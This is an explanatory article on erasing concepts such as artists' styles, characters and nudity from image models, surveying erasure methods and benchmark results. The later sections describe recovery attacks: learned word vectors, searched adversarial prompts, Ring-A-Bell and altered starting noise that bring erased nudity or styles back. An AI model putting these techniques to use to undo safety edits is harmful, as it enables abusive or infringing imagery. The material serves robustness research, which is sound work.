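# Can a narrow capability be removed from a neural network while related ones are kept? Evidence from erasing artists, characters and objects in image models

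## What does it mean to erase a concept from an image model?

Concept erasure means changing a trained image model so that it no longer produces one chosen thing, such as Van Gogh's style, Iron Man or cats. The model should still draw everything else as well as before. Researchers have published methods for this since 2023, mostly for Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model whose weights (the learned numbers that make up the network) anyone can download.

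Developers of language models and biological models would like to remove knowledge that helps somebody build a weapon or break into a computer system, while keeping related knowledge of medicine, chemistry and programming. Nobody has settled whether a trained network's abilities can be separated that cleanly.

Image models are convenient for studying capability removal. Anyone can see whether a picture contains a cat, whereas it takes an expert to judge whether a chemistry answer would help a poisoner. Testers can prompt for the erased concept by name. And because the weights are public, outsiders can use them to try to undo an erasure.

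### From noise to picture

Stable Diffusion consists of an autoencoder, a denoiser and a text encoder (Kim and Qi, 2025, *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*). The design goes back to *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). The autoencoder compresses a picture into a smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and can expand it again. The denoiser works on latents because that takes far less computing than working on pixels.

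To train the denoiser, developers take the latent z₀ of a captioned picture and blend it with random noise ε:

z_t = α_t · z₀ + σ_t · ε

The step t sets how much of the blend is noise, from almost none to all of it. The denoiser takes the blend z_t, the step and the caption c, and estimates the noise ε. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, c, t)‖², where ε_θ is the estimate. A network can do this well only if its weights contain a lot of information about how things look. To separate noise from a partly obscured cat, for example, it needs information about the shape of cats.

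During generation, the program starts from pure noise. It subtracts part of the noise that the denoiser predicts, feeds the result back into the denoiser, and repeats, commonly for fifty rounds. The autoencoder then expands the finished latent into an image.

The prompt enters through the text encoder, which turns it into a row of vectors, roughly one per word. Stable Diffusion's encoder comes from CLIP, a network that its developers trained to match pictures with captions. Inside the denoiser, cross-attention layers let these vectors influence the image:

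softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Each location in the picture has a query (a row of Q), and each word has a key (a row of K) and a value (a row of V). The length of each key vector is d. The layer compares a location's query with every key, converts the matches into weights that add up to one, and gives the location the weighted average of the values. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) prints the weights as one map per word, showing which parts of a picture words such as "bear" and "bird" control.

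However, some layers of the denoiser can help produce an object even when the prompt doesn't name it. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) compared two similar pictures of cars, only one of which came from a prompt containing the word "car". Cross-attention's contribution depended on the word, but the self-attention layers, through which parts of the image influence one another, contributed to the car's features in both pictures.

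Most image models also strengthen the prompt's pull with classifier-free guidance, a technique from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training the developers blank out the caption at random for some of the examples, so that one network learns to predict noise both with a prompt and without. At every step of generation the program makes both predictions and combines them:

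guided prediction = ε_θ(z_t, ∅) + w · [ε_θ(z_t, c) − ε_θ(z_t, ∅)]

Here ∅ is the empty prompt, and the bracket is the difference that the prompt makes. *Generative Models* (2026) explains that a strength w of 0 ignores the prompt, 1 gives the plain prompted prediction, and anything above 1 moves further away from what the model would have drawn unprompted. A typical value is 7.5. Ho and Salimans found that more guidance improves individual images but reduces variety. (Their w is one lower than the w used here because they arrange the formula differently.) A negative w steers away from the prompt, and some erasure methods use this.

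Nearly all the evidence concerns this one design. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares 23 erasure methods. Of these, 20 have results or working code for the first generation of Stable Diffusion, and only six for the newer Flux. Flux learns by a related procedure, flow matching, and mixes text and image in shared layers without separate cross-attention (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025, *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*). Results that depend on cross-attention may therefore not carry over to Flux.

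### What people want gone, and why

Li, Liu and colleagues define a concept as a kind of content, a particular person or a visual quality that words can describe and that is recognisable in the finished picture. This includes an artist's style, a cartoon character, a celebrity's face, an object such as a church, and nudity. Xie and colleagues also count abstractions such as "freedom", but most experiments use concepts that a detector can identify.

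One of the first motives for erasing concepts was to stop models from imitating artists. Users of Stable Diffusion had discovered that they could imitate an artist's work with a prompt such as "art in the style of" followed by the artist's name, and by 2023 several artists had sued the makers of the model. Gandikota and colleagues tested erasure on artists whom people had reported as imitated, including Kelly McKernan and Thomas Kinkade. Film studios similarly object to the copying of their characters. Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal were still suing the image company Midjourney over copyright in 2026, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. Another motive is to prevent abuse, including pornographic pictures and faked images of real people.

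The obvious remedies, filtering a model's output and retraining it on cleaned data, had not worked well. The first release of Stable Diffusion came with a filter that blocked explicit images after the model had generated them, but the code was public, so users could switch the filter off. Retraining is more thorough but takes a lot of computing. Stable Diffusion 2.0, trained on data with explicit images filtered out, took 150,000 GPU-hours. Gandikota and colleagues found that it still produced 417 images with exposed body parts on a set of 4,703 prompts, compared with 796 for version 1.4. Acting on an artist's complaint after release would have required another round of training. Gandikota and colleagues instead proposed an erasure method that took 1,000 small training updates and no new images.

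Some researchers call concept erasure "concept unlearning", which is easy to confuse with machine unlearning in its older sense. The older kind tries to cancel the influence of particular training examples, such as one person's records after a request under privacy law. Nobody can list which of the billions of training images taught a model what nudity looks like, so concept erasure tries to remove the ability without identifying the images it came from.

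### Three tests of an erasure

An erasure has to pass three tests, which *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) calls effectiveness, preservation and robustness.

An erasure is effective if the target does not appear when someone asks for it in ordinary words. That paper's protocol prompts the erased model for 100 pictures of the target and checks each one with a detector.

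Preservation means that other concepts survive. The same protocol tests this by generating 25 images for each concept from the target's domain and one for each of 5,000 captions from COCO, a standard photograph collection, then comparing them all with the original model's output. Related concepts, which are close to the target in meaning or appearance, are usually the hardest to preserve. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) erase "horse" from a model and check how this affects its images of donkeys. Harm to anything that should have been preserved is called collateral damage. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) argues that most benchmarks focus on the strength of an erasure and pay too little attention to related concepts.

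An erasure is robust if the model still doesn't produce the target when someone tries to recover it. Such attempts are called recovery attacks, and they include searching for unusual prompts, altering the starting noise and training the model further. In 2023, Gandikota and colleagues wrote that users could not circumvent their erasure even with access to the weights. Other researchers soon circumvented it, and robustness has been a standard test since.

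People who download an image model often fine-tune it, that is, train it a little more on a few pictures of their own, to add a pet or a favourite style. They may have no interest in the erased concept. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Erased but Recoverable* that an erasure should also survive this kind of innocent use, which the provider cannot control after release.

A high score on one test means little by itself. A model that outputs a grey square for every prompt scores perfectly on effectiveness and robustness, and an unmodified model scores perfectly on preservation. Li, Liu and colleagues therefore combine the three tests into one optimisation problem, which is to maximise the erasure rate while keeping both the change to the kept concepts and the success of the best available attack below set limits.

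### Lost cats, or a lost word

Suppose someone erases cats from an image model, types "a cat", and gets a sofa. The denoiser may have lost the ability to draw cats. Or that ability may be fully intact, and only the link from the word has changed, so that "cat" now produces a sofa.

*Suppression* means that the target no longer appears under ordinary prompts, whatever information about it the model retains. *Removal* is a much stronger claim. It means that the model is no more able to produce a cat than a model that was never trained on cats. That baseline is not zero, because a model trained without cats would still have been trained on lynxes and small dogs, and might get fairly close.

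The sofa doesn't show whether the concept was removed or the prompt just no longer leads to it. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, observe that a diffusion model returns a coherent picture even for a meaningless string such as "asdf hjasfk". We would therefore expect a coherent picture of the wrong thing in either case.

There are reasons to suspect that erasure only redirects the word for a concept and leaves the model able to generate the concept. In the experiment above, the self-attention layers helped to form the car without the word "car", so an edit to how the model handles the word could leave those layers unchanged. *VisualErase* (2026) also notes that many methods explicitly redirect the target's prompts to some other concept. Lu and colleagues draw a similar line between "guidance-based avoidance", which diverts the model from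 a concept it can still generate, and "destruction-based removal", which lowers the likelihood of the concept itself. Their second category describes how a method works, and only further tests can show whether such a method removes the concept in the strict sense.

### Reading the numbers

Four measures recur throughout this literature.

| Measure | What it is | For the target | For everything else |
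|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier accuracy | Share of images in which an image classifier finds the named concept | Low is good | High is good |
| CLIP score | How closely an image matches a text, as computed with CLIP | Low is good | High is good |
| FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) | Statistical distance between two sets of images | Rarely used | Low is good |
| Attack success rate | Share of recovery attempts that bring the target back | Low is good | Not used |

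Lu and colleagues tested seven erasure methods on ten objects and three artists' styles. For the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4, classifier accuracy was 78%. The practical ceiling is well below 100% because neither the model nor the classifier is perfect. The CLIP score, which *CLIPScore* (2021) introduced for judging image captions, was about 30. After erasure, with ordinary prompts, accuracy fell to between 0 and 4.4%, and the CLIP score fell to between roughly 20 and 24. Because the CLIP score stays far above zero even when the target has vanished, its useful range here is about ten points, and a difference of three is large.

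FID comes from *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017). A network that classifies photographs turns every image into a list of features, and the calculation compares the mean m and the covariance C of those features across the two sets:

FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

FID is zero when two sets of images have the same statistics, and it rises as image quality falls. But it averages over thousands of varied scenes, so a model could lose the ability to draw donkeys and its FID would barely change. A good FID is therefore weak evidence that related concepts were kept.

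The attack success rate is only as reliable as the detector and attacks used to measure it. Li, Liu and colleagues warn that an attack can score highly by fooling the detector without producing a recognisable picture of the target, so they also check the CLIP score. A low rate shows that the tested attacks failed, but a better attack might still succeed.

Metric names can also be misleading. The "erasure success rate" in the survey by Xie and colleagues counts images that still contain the target, so lower is better, while the "forgetting success rate" in *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) counts images that no longer contain it, so higher is better.

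## How do the erasure methods work?

Most erasure methods change some of a model's weights so that the target's prompt leads to a different prediction. They differ in which weights they change and in what the new prediction should be. Kim and Qi give a general formula for the methods that rely on fine-tuning, which amounts to this:

minimise ‖ε_θ(z_t, c, t) − desired prediction‖²

Here c is the prompt for the target, and θ is the set of weights that training may change. The desired prediction usually comes from the original model, so nobody has to collect new images.

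### ESD: negative guidance built into the weights

Gandikota and colleagues called their 2023 method Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD. They wanted a model that generates an image less often the more clearly it shows the concept:

P_new(x) ∝ P_old(x) / P_old(c | x)^η

P_old(x) is the probability that the original model generates image x, P_old(c | x) is the probability that x shows concept c, and η sets the strength of the erasure. Bayes' rule turns P_old(c | x) into P_old(x | c) · P(c) / P_old(x). Taking logarithms and then the gradient with respect to x gives

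∇log P_new(x) = ∇log P_old(x) − η · [∇log P_old(x | c) − ∇log P_old(x)]

P(c) drops out because it does not depend on the image. The gradients point towards more probable images, and so does removing noise, so a denoiser's noise prediction is the same gradient up to a scale factor. Replacing each gradient with the matching prediction gives ESD's training target, where θ₀ is a frozen copy of the original weights:

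desired prediction = ε_θ₀(z_t, ∅, t) − η · [ε_θ₀(z_t, c, t) − ε_θ₀(z_t, ∅, t)]

This is the formula for classifier-free guidance with a strength of −η. Users can apply negative guidance while generating an image, but anyone who runs the model can leave it out, so ESD trains its effect into the weights. At each training step, the edited model partly denoises an image of the target. The frozen copy then predicts the noise with and without the prompt, and the update moves the edited model's prompted prediction towards the formula's combination of those two predictions.

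The method has two versions. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters the denoiser, and ESD-u changes only the other layers. When Gandikota and colleagues erased Van Gogh with ESD-x, his style vanished from pictures whose prompt named him, and other artists' styles hardly changed. ESD-u also removed features of Van Gogh's style from pictures in other artists' styles. The researchers therefore recommend ESD-x for styles and ESD-u for nudity, which often appears even when the prompt does not mention it. *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* (2024) also found that ESD-u removed much more nudity than ESD-x.

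The first results, from 2023, were good for styles and mixed for objects. Thirteen people rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that a picture came from the same artist as five real works. Genuine works averaged 3.85, the unmodified model's imitations 3.21 and pictures from ESD-x models 1.12. Gandikota and colleagues also used ESD-u to erase ten object classes, one per model. Average classifier accuracy on the erased class fell from 78.2% to 12.6%, but accuracy on the other nine classes also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%. Accuracy for churches fell only to 54.2%, because the model had sometimes dropped the crosses and kept drawing the buildings.

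Raising η erases more of the target concept but also does more damage to other concepts. With η = 1, ESD-u removed 83% of nudity and cut accuracy on ordinary objects by 7%. With η = 10, it removed 92% and cut accuracy by 34%. Researchers still use ESD for comparison, as in *FlowErase-RL* (2026).

### Concept ablation: Grumpy Cat becomes a cat

ESD pushes the model away from the target without specifying what should appear instead. *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which the user chooses a replacement, called the anchor. The anchor is usually a broader category, so Grumpy Cat becomes "cat", R2D2 becomes "robot" and a Van Gogh becomes a generic painting.

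The aim is that the target's prompt c should produce the same distribution of images as the anchor's prompt a. Kumari and colleagues measure the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Each denoising step in a diffusion model draws from a normal distribution with a fixed variance, and the mean depends on the predicted noise. The divergence at each step therefore reduces to the squared difference between two noise predictions:

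minimise ‖ε_θ(z_t, a, t) − ε_θ(z_t, c, t)‖²

The training treats the first term as fixed, so the prediction for "Grumpy Cat" moves towards the one for "cat".

To get training data, Kumari and colleagues had ChatGPT write 200 prompts containing the word "cat", generated 1,000 images from them with the original model, and then replaced "cat" with "Grumpy Cat" in the prompts. Because "Grumpy Cat" contains the word "cat", this training might also have changed how the model draws ordinary cats, so they also trained it on cat pictures with their unaltered prompts.

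The pictures in this training set show ordinary cats, so the procedure doesn't directly change how the model would finish a half-formed picture of Grumpy Cat. Kumari and colleagues also tried training on pictures of the target, which did slightly better on styles but worse on characters.

In the original tests, ablation replaced Grumpy Cat, Snoopy, Nemo and R2D2 with a generic cat, dog, fish and robot after about five minutes of training for each. The clearest measurements come from eight prompts that each made the unmodified model reproduce a particular training image almost exactly. Ablation reduced the average share of near-copies among the outputs from 60.1% to 0.3%. It also erased the combination "kids with guns" from a model that could still draw kids and guns separately.

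The erasure depended quite closely on the wording of the prompt. After Kumari and colleagues erased Van Gogh, the model still generated *The Starry Night* when they asked for it by title. When they changed only the vector for the target's name, a small spelling mistake brought the character back. Changing the cross-attention layers was more robust to misspellings.

### Editing cross-attention without training

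Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, replaced training with a calculation that takes less than a minute. Their method, UCE, changes only the matrices that turn a word's vector c into its key and value in each cross-attention layer. These matrices are linear (the key is simply W · c), so finding better ones is a least-squares problem:

minimise over W: Σ_erase ‖W·c_i − W_old·a_i‖² + Σ_preserve ‖W·p_j − W_old·p_j‖²

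The first sum gives each erased concept c_i the old output of its replacement a_i, such as "art" for an artist's name or the empty prompt for nudity. The second sum holds the output steady for every concept p_j on a list of things to keep. Setting the derivative to zero gives the exact answer:

W = (Σ W_old·a_i·c_iᵀ + Σ W_old·p_j·p_jᵀ) · (Σ c_i·c_iᵀ + Σ p_j·p_jᵀ)⁻¹

Later versions add a term λ‖W − W_old‖², which discourages large changes. As *Empty SPACE* (2026) notes, it also guarantees that the inverse exists.

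The formula helps to explain why related concepts are at risk. Suppose somebody erases a single word c, replaces it with a, and preserves nothing explicitly. With the extra term, the solution simplifies to

W = W_old + W_old·(a − c)·cᵀ / (‖c‖² + λ)

For any other word d, the output then shifts by W_old·(a − c), multiplied by cᵀd / (‖c‖² + λ). The shift is proportional to cᵀd, the overlap between the vectors for d and the erased word c. If "horse" and "donkey" have similar vectors, erasing "horse" also changes the output for "donkey", unless "donkey" is on the list of things to keep.

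In the 2023 tests, this simple edit did better than ESD-u on the same ten objects. Accuracy on the erased class fell from 78.2% to 2.6%, while accuracy on the other nine rose from 78.2% to 79.8%, even though the edit was not given a list of things to keep. But these ten classes include a fish, a church and a golf ball, which have little in common, so the test could easily miss harm to closely related concepts.

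UCE can also erase many concepts at once, but erasing too many makes the model much worse at drawing anything. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues erased growing numbers of artists from a list of 1,000 and preserved the rest. Erasing 100 artists lowered the CLIP score on ordinary captions only from 31.3 to 30.1. Erasing 500 lowered it to 21.1 and raised FID from 14.5 to 72.4.

**RECE.** UCE gives the word "nudity" a harmless output, but some other vector may now produce the old one. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, calculate that vector directly. They look for a c′ that gives the same keys and values in the edited model as c gave in the original:

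minimise over c′: Σ_layers ‖W_new·c′ − W_old·c‖² + λ‖c′‖²

This too has an exact solution:

c′ = (λI + Σ W_newᵀ·W_new)⁻¹ · (Σ W_newᵀ·W_old) · c

A model from which UCE had erased nudity generated nude images again when given c′. This is unsurprising because UCE multiplies each layer's old matrix by a second matrix that depends only on the word vectors and is therefore the same in every layer. If the second matrix has an inverse, one vector can restore the original keys and values throughout the denoiser.

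RECE erases c′ with UCE's formula, calculates a new c′, and repeats. Gong and colleagues used three rounds for nudity and one for styles, and the whole process takes about three seconds. Erasing an unrestricted c′ badly damaged unrelated images, so RECE uses the term λ‖c′‖² to keep c′ small. On a standard set of 4,703 prompts, a detector found 646 exposed body parts in the unmodified model's images, 186 after UCE and 66 after RECE.

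**MACE.** Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) designed this method to erase up to 100 concepts from one model. They wrote that earlier methods typically handled fewer than five, although UCE's results for 100 artists had already been published. MACE builds on the observation that the text encoder mixes information between words, so the vectors for the other words in "a photo of a puppy" also carry some information about the puppy. When they replaced the vector for "puppy" with the one for the end of the prompt, the model still drew a puppy.

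MACE therefore works in three stages:

1. A least-squares edit like UCE's changes the words around the target. In a prompt about an airplane, for example, the surrounding words receive the keys and values they would have had if the prompt had been about the sky.
2. For each concept, MACE trains a small add-on to the key and value matrices, called a LoRA. It consists of two narrow matrices whose product joins the original weights. Using eight generated pictures of the target, with the target's outline marked, the training reduces the attention that this part of the picture pays to the target's name.
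3. A second least-squares calculation merges all the add-ons into one set of weights. Simply averaging them had made them interfere with one another.

The second stage mostly trains on the later steps of denoising. When a model draws a portrait of the actor Paul Walker, the early steps produce only a vague outline of a face, and the features specific to him appear later. Changing the early steps could therefore damage portraits of other people called Paul.

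Lu, Wang and colleagues reported that MACE gave better results than earlier methods for objects, celebrities, styles and explicit content. In a re-test for *VisualErase*, a classifier recognised Van Gogh's style in 4% of a MACE model's images, compared with 76% for the unmodified model. But the CLIP score for ordinary captions fell from 26.6 to 23.5, the largest drop among the eight older methods in that test.

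### Making the concept itself less likely

All of these methods train the model to match a new prediction when given the target's prompt. Gradient ascent instead raises the denoiser's error on pictures of the target. This is the opposite of ordinary training, which lowers the error on pictures and so makes the model more likely to generate similar ones.

Kumari and colleagues used this as a baseline, in the form

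minimise max(1 − L(x*, c), 0) + λ‖θ − θ₀‖

where L(x*, c) is the usual training error on pictures x* of the target with prompt c. The first term stops pushing once the error reaches 1, and the second keeps the weights near their original values. Unlike concept ablation, this training acts directly on half-formed pictures of the target.

The first results were poor. As training went on, the model produced noise when asked for the target, and related concepts degraded more than under ablation. Erasing R2D2, for example, damaged BB8, another *Star Wars* robot. A model can predict noise badly in many ways, and the objective does not favour one that leaves other pictures intact. *Unmasking the Veil* (2024) calls the technique the naive approach to the problem.

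Task vectors reach a similar goal by a detour. Somebody first fine-tunes a copy of the model on pictures of the target, so that the copy becomes better at drawing it. The difference between the two sets of weights is the task vector, and subtracting it from the original should make the model worse at drawing the target:

θ_new = θ₀ − α · (θ_tuned − θ₀)

The number α sets how much of the task vector is subtracted. If the fine-tuning were one small step, the subtraction would be the same as a step of gradient ascent, because fine-tuning moves down the slope of the error and subtraction moves up it. Over many steps the two differ, because gradient ascent calculates each new direction from an increasingly damaged model, while the task vector comes from a copy that still works. But the subtraction has no term that protects other concepts. If fine-tuning on horses also improves the copy's images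 of donkeys, subtracting the vector will probably make the original model's images of donkeys worse.

### Erasing again whatever brings it back

RECE's loop belongs to a broader approach that borrows from adversarial training, in which developers attack a model during training to make it harder to attack later. *Receler* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023), an early example, adds small "eraser" layers after the cross-attention layers and trains them against prompts optimised to restore the concept.

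AdvUnlearn, from 2024, consists of two nested problems, according to the survey by Xie and colleagues. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) describes how such a scheme works. The inner problem is to find a prompt that makes the erased model produce the target again. The outer problem is to change the weights so that this prompt fails too, using ESD's objective. AdvUnlearn adds a second loss for a list of concepts to keep:

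L_retain = average over kept prompts c of ‖ε_new(z_t, c) − ε_old(z_t, c)‖²

AdvUnlearn changes the text encoder and leaves the denoiser alone. Kim and Qi point out that an encoder edited by this kind of method also works in other image models that use CLIP. But the denoiser's weights still contain whatever they did before about how Van Gogh painted, so AdvUnlearn is by design a form of suppression, however well it resists unusual prompts.

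STEREO alternates between searching for an artificial word that restores the concept and erasing the concept again. In the *VisualErase* re-test, neither AdvUnlearn nor STEREO produced any recognisable Van Goghs under ordinary prompts, compared with 2% for ESD, 12% for concept ablation and 18% for RECE. STEREO's resistance came with a modest loss of image quality, as FID on ordinary captions (lower is better) rose from 14.0 to 15.8, while AdvUnlearn's was almost unchanged at 14.1. All of these methods do worse when somebody is trying to recover the concept.

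### Why Flux and video models need something else

Many of these methods depend on how Stable Diffusion handles a prompt. Its cross-attention layers all receive the same fixed vectors from the text encoder, so UCE can treat a word as one known vector c and solve for the weights. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) therefore limits UCE to models with linear cross-attention projections. It also rules out MACE for autoregressive image models, which generate a picture piece by piece and have no denoising schedule.

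*EraseAnything++* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes problems with erasing concepts from Flux and the video model Open-Sora. Flux puts the prompt and picture positions into one sequence, where every position can attend to every other. The word vectors therefore change from layer to layer, partly in response to the picture, so there is no fixed vector c to put into UCE's formula.

Both models also rely on T5, a text encoder for whole sentences. Fan and colleagues compared T5's vector for "nude" with those of more than 30,000 other words, and the closest were "lean", "deer" and "girl". T5's vectors are therefore of little use to methods that use word vectors to find synonyms or related concepts. T5's output for a prompt is also about 18 times larger than CLIP's, so searching for adversarial prompts takes much more computation.

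Flow matching is a smaller obstacle. A flow-matching model predicts a velocity, the direction from noise towards a picture, whereas the original Stable Diffusion predicts noise. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) calls ESD "fundamentally incompatible" with Stable Diffusion 3 for roughly this reason. That seems too strong, since Fan and colleagues use ESD's formula with velocities in place of noise predictions.

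Their tests on Flux used the same prompts, detector and detection threshold that Gong and colleagues used on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table compares how many exposed body parts the detector found in each set of tests.

| Method | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Flux |
|---|---|---|
| None | 646 | 605 |
| ESD-u | 121 | 312 |
| Concept ablation | 95 | 344 |
| UCE | 186 | 173 |
| EraseAnything++ | – | 182 |

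On Flux, ESD-u and concept ablation lost much of the effect they had on Stable Diffusion. UCE erased about as much as before, but it lowered the CLIP score for ordinary captions from 30.9 to 24.6, whereas the score had barely changed on Stable Diffusion. Fan and colleagues adapted these older methods to Flux themselves, so a different adaptation might work better.

EraseAnything++ trains a LoRA on the layers that bring the prompt's vectors into Flux's attention. Its erasure loss combines the ESD formula with a penalty on the attention that goes to the target's name. Setting that attention to zero also works, but misspelling the name, such as "soccerrs" for "soccer", gets around it. Its preservation loss keeps predictions for other concepts the same. A further term is meant to make the target's attention pattern resemble those of three unrelated concepts. GPT-4o picks these concepts because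 T5's vectors are unreliable for choosing them.

The two losses often conflict, since a change that erases more may also damage more. EraseAnything++ therefore limits how much the preservation loss may rise at each step. If g_e and g_p are the gradients for erasure and preservation and s is the permitted rise, the update follows

g_e + λ·g_p, with λ = max(0, (−g_p·g_e − s) / ‖g_p‖²)

When the two gradients are compatible, λ is zero and the update uses only the erasure gradient. When they conflict by more than s, the formula adds just enough of the preservation gradient to keep the conflict within that limit. Calculating both gradients separately would double the computation, so in practice the method estimates λ from changes in the preservation loss.

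Erasing a concept from video is harder because some layers pass information between frames, so a concept that is absent from the first frame can reappear later. EraseAnything++ erases the concept from the first frame and then trains the layers that connect the frames. When Fan and colleagues erased ten object classes from Open-Sora, one at a time, accuracy on the erased class fell from 78.4% to 5.9%, while accuracy on the others fell only from 78.4% to 76.5%. The object came back in 7% of the videos that had started without it, compared with 24% when the training across frames was left out.

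| Method | Parts changed | Goal | What it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | Cross-attention layers | Match negative guidance | No explicit protection |
| ESD-u | All other denoiser layers | Match negative guidance | No explicit protection |
| Concept ablation | Usually cross-attention keys and values | Make the target's prompt act like the anchor's | The anchor, through continued training on it |
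| UCE | Cross-attention keys and values | Give the target's name another concept's output | A chosen list of concepts |
| RECE | Same as UCE | Also erase the vectors that restore the target | UCE's list, and small vectors to limit each edit |
| MACE | Cross-attention keys and values, through LoRAs | Clear the target from surrounding words and reduce attention to its name | General captions, chosen concepts and the early denoising steps |
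| Gradient ascent | Chosen denoiser weights | Raise the error on pictures of the target | Closeness to the original weights |
| Task vectors | Whichever weights the fine-tuning changed | Reverse what fine-tuning on the target adds | No explicit protection |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | Make prompts that restore the target fail | Predictions for a list of kept concepts |
| EraseAnything++ | Flux's text projections, through a LoRA | Match negative guidance and reduce attention to the target's name | Other concepts, with a limit on damage per step |

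## Can an erased concept be brought back without retraining the model?

An erased concept can usually be brought back without changing the model's weights. Testers have recovered objects, styles and nudity from nearly every kind of erased model by changing its inputs, such as the prompt or the starting noise, or by altering the activity inside the denoiser while it runs. Success rates vary widely between erasure methods, and the methods that resist best tend to do the most damage to other concepts.

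Most of these tests need white-box access, meaning the tester can read the model's weights and run calculations through them. Anyone who downloads an erased model has this access, but people who use a model through a company's website normally don't.

### A new word for the erased concept

Textual inversion searches for an artificial word vector that makes a frozen model draw a given subject. People normally use it to get pictures of their own dog or a favourite toy. The tester adds noise to one or more pictures of the subject and adjusts the vector v to reduce the usual training error:

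minimise over v: ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, [c, v], t)‖²

Here [c, v] is an ordinary prompt with the new vector inserted, and the weights θ stay fixed. If an edit has only redirected the target's name, another vector may still make the model generate the concept. Minh Pham and colleagues searched for such vectors in erased models in 2023, under the name Concept Inversion, and found them for concepts that several methods had supposedly erased.

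In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on a larger scale. They used three methods to erase ten everyday classes, such as airplanes, cats and trucks, from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and used an object detector to count how often each class came back. The unmodified model drew the requested object 96.1% of the time.

| What the tester supplies | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
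| Ordinary prompt | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Adversarial prompt | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Word vector learned on the erased model | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Word vector learned on the original model | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Starting noise computed with the erased model | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |
| Starting noise computed with the original model | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |

With a learned vector, the models edited with ESD and UCE drew the target almost as reliably as the unmodified model. Receler did better because its training includes similar attacks, but the target still appeared in more than half of the pictures. The fourth row shows the results when a tester learns the vector on the public original and then uses it on the erased version, which is possible even if a company keeps the erased model on its own servers. This works much less well. When Weng and colleagues added a little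 random noise to the reference pictures before learning the vector, the rate for ESD rose from 41.2% to 74.0%.

Van Gogh's style comes back even more easily. In *On the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Beerens, Richardson and colleagues (2025) learned 500 vectors for each of six models from which the style had been erased. For every model, more than 91% of the resulting pictures counted as Van Goghs. One model used AdvUnlearn, which changes only the text encoder. A learned vector bypasses the encoder and goes directly to the unaltered denoiser, so a vector that restores the style must exist.

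The same researchers started their searches from many points, including strings of random characters, and found a working vector close to nearly every one. An erasure method that blocks a few known vectors therefore leaves many others that still work.

### Searching for a prompt

A learned vector usually matches no word that anyone could type. Prompt searches use only tokens from the model's vocabulary, which are the words and word fragments that the text encoder reads. The resulting prompt often looks like gibberish, but anyone can paste it into an image generator.

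UnlearnDiffAtk, from 2023, adjusts a set of probabilities over the possible tokens until the resulting prompt restores the target. RECORD, the method of Beerens and colleagues, changes one token at a time and keeps a change only if it reduces the gap between two predictions:

minimise over y: ‖ε_θ(z_t, y, t) − ε_θ₀(z_t, y_target, t)‖²

The first term is the erased model's prediction for the candidate prompt y. The second is the original model's prediction for a prompt that names the target. The goal is therefore to find text that makes the erased model behave as the original did.

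In tests on Van Gogh's style, the RECORD attack raised the share of successful pictures from 3.4% to 64.0% for ESD, from 32.2% to 94.0% for concept ablation and from 0.8% to 33.0% for AdvUnlearn. Another attack, UnlearnDiffAtk, reached 5.4%, 17.0% and 2.8%. Its result for concept ablation is worse than typing the artist's name, so the comparison probably understates what UnlearnDiffAtk can do. Every attack optimised 64 tokens, which may not suit UnlearnDiffAtk.

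The classifier also labelled pictures as Van Goghs rather easily. Its only options were 50 artists and a blank, so a picture could count as a Van Gogh by resembling his work more than that of the other 49. Even without an attack, it labelled 52.8% of the pictures from the UCE model as Van Goghs. The increases under attack are therefore more informative than the absolute rates.

In tests by Beerens and colleagues, RECORD rarely recovered concepts erased with ScissorHands, a method that damages image quality more than the others. It recovered churches in 8.6% of pictures, parachutes in 2.0% and garbage trucks in 1.0%. Ordinary prompts had produced garbage trucks 9.2% of the time. These results are an exception to the paper's conclusion that erased models "can always be recalled".

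Other attacks need less access. Ring-A-Bell, for example, requires the text encoder but not the erased denoiser. It compares the encoder's output for pairs of prompts that differ only in the target, such as "a nude girl" and "a clothed girl", and averages the differences to get a direction for the concept. It then looks for a prompt that lies in that direction. Weng and colleagues used Ring-A-Bell to create the adversarial prompts in their tests. These prompts more than doubled the rate for ESD but had no effect on Receler.

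Concept arithmetic, which Vitali Petsiuk and Kate Saenko proposed, doesn't search for a prompt at all. It relies on the fact that a diffusion model can follow several prompts at once, because the program can add up their effects at every step:

combined prediction = ε_θ(z_t, ∅) + Σ w_i · [ε_θ(z_t, c_i) − ε_θ(z_t, ∅)]

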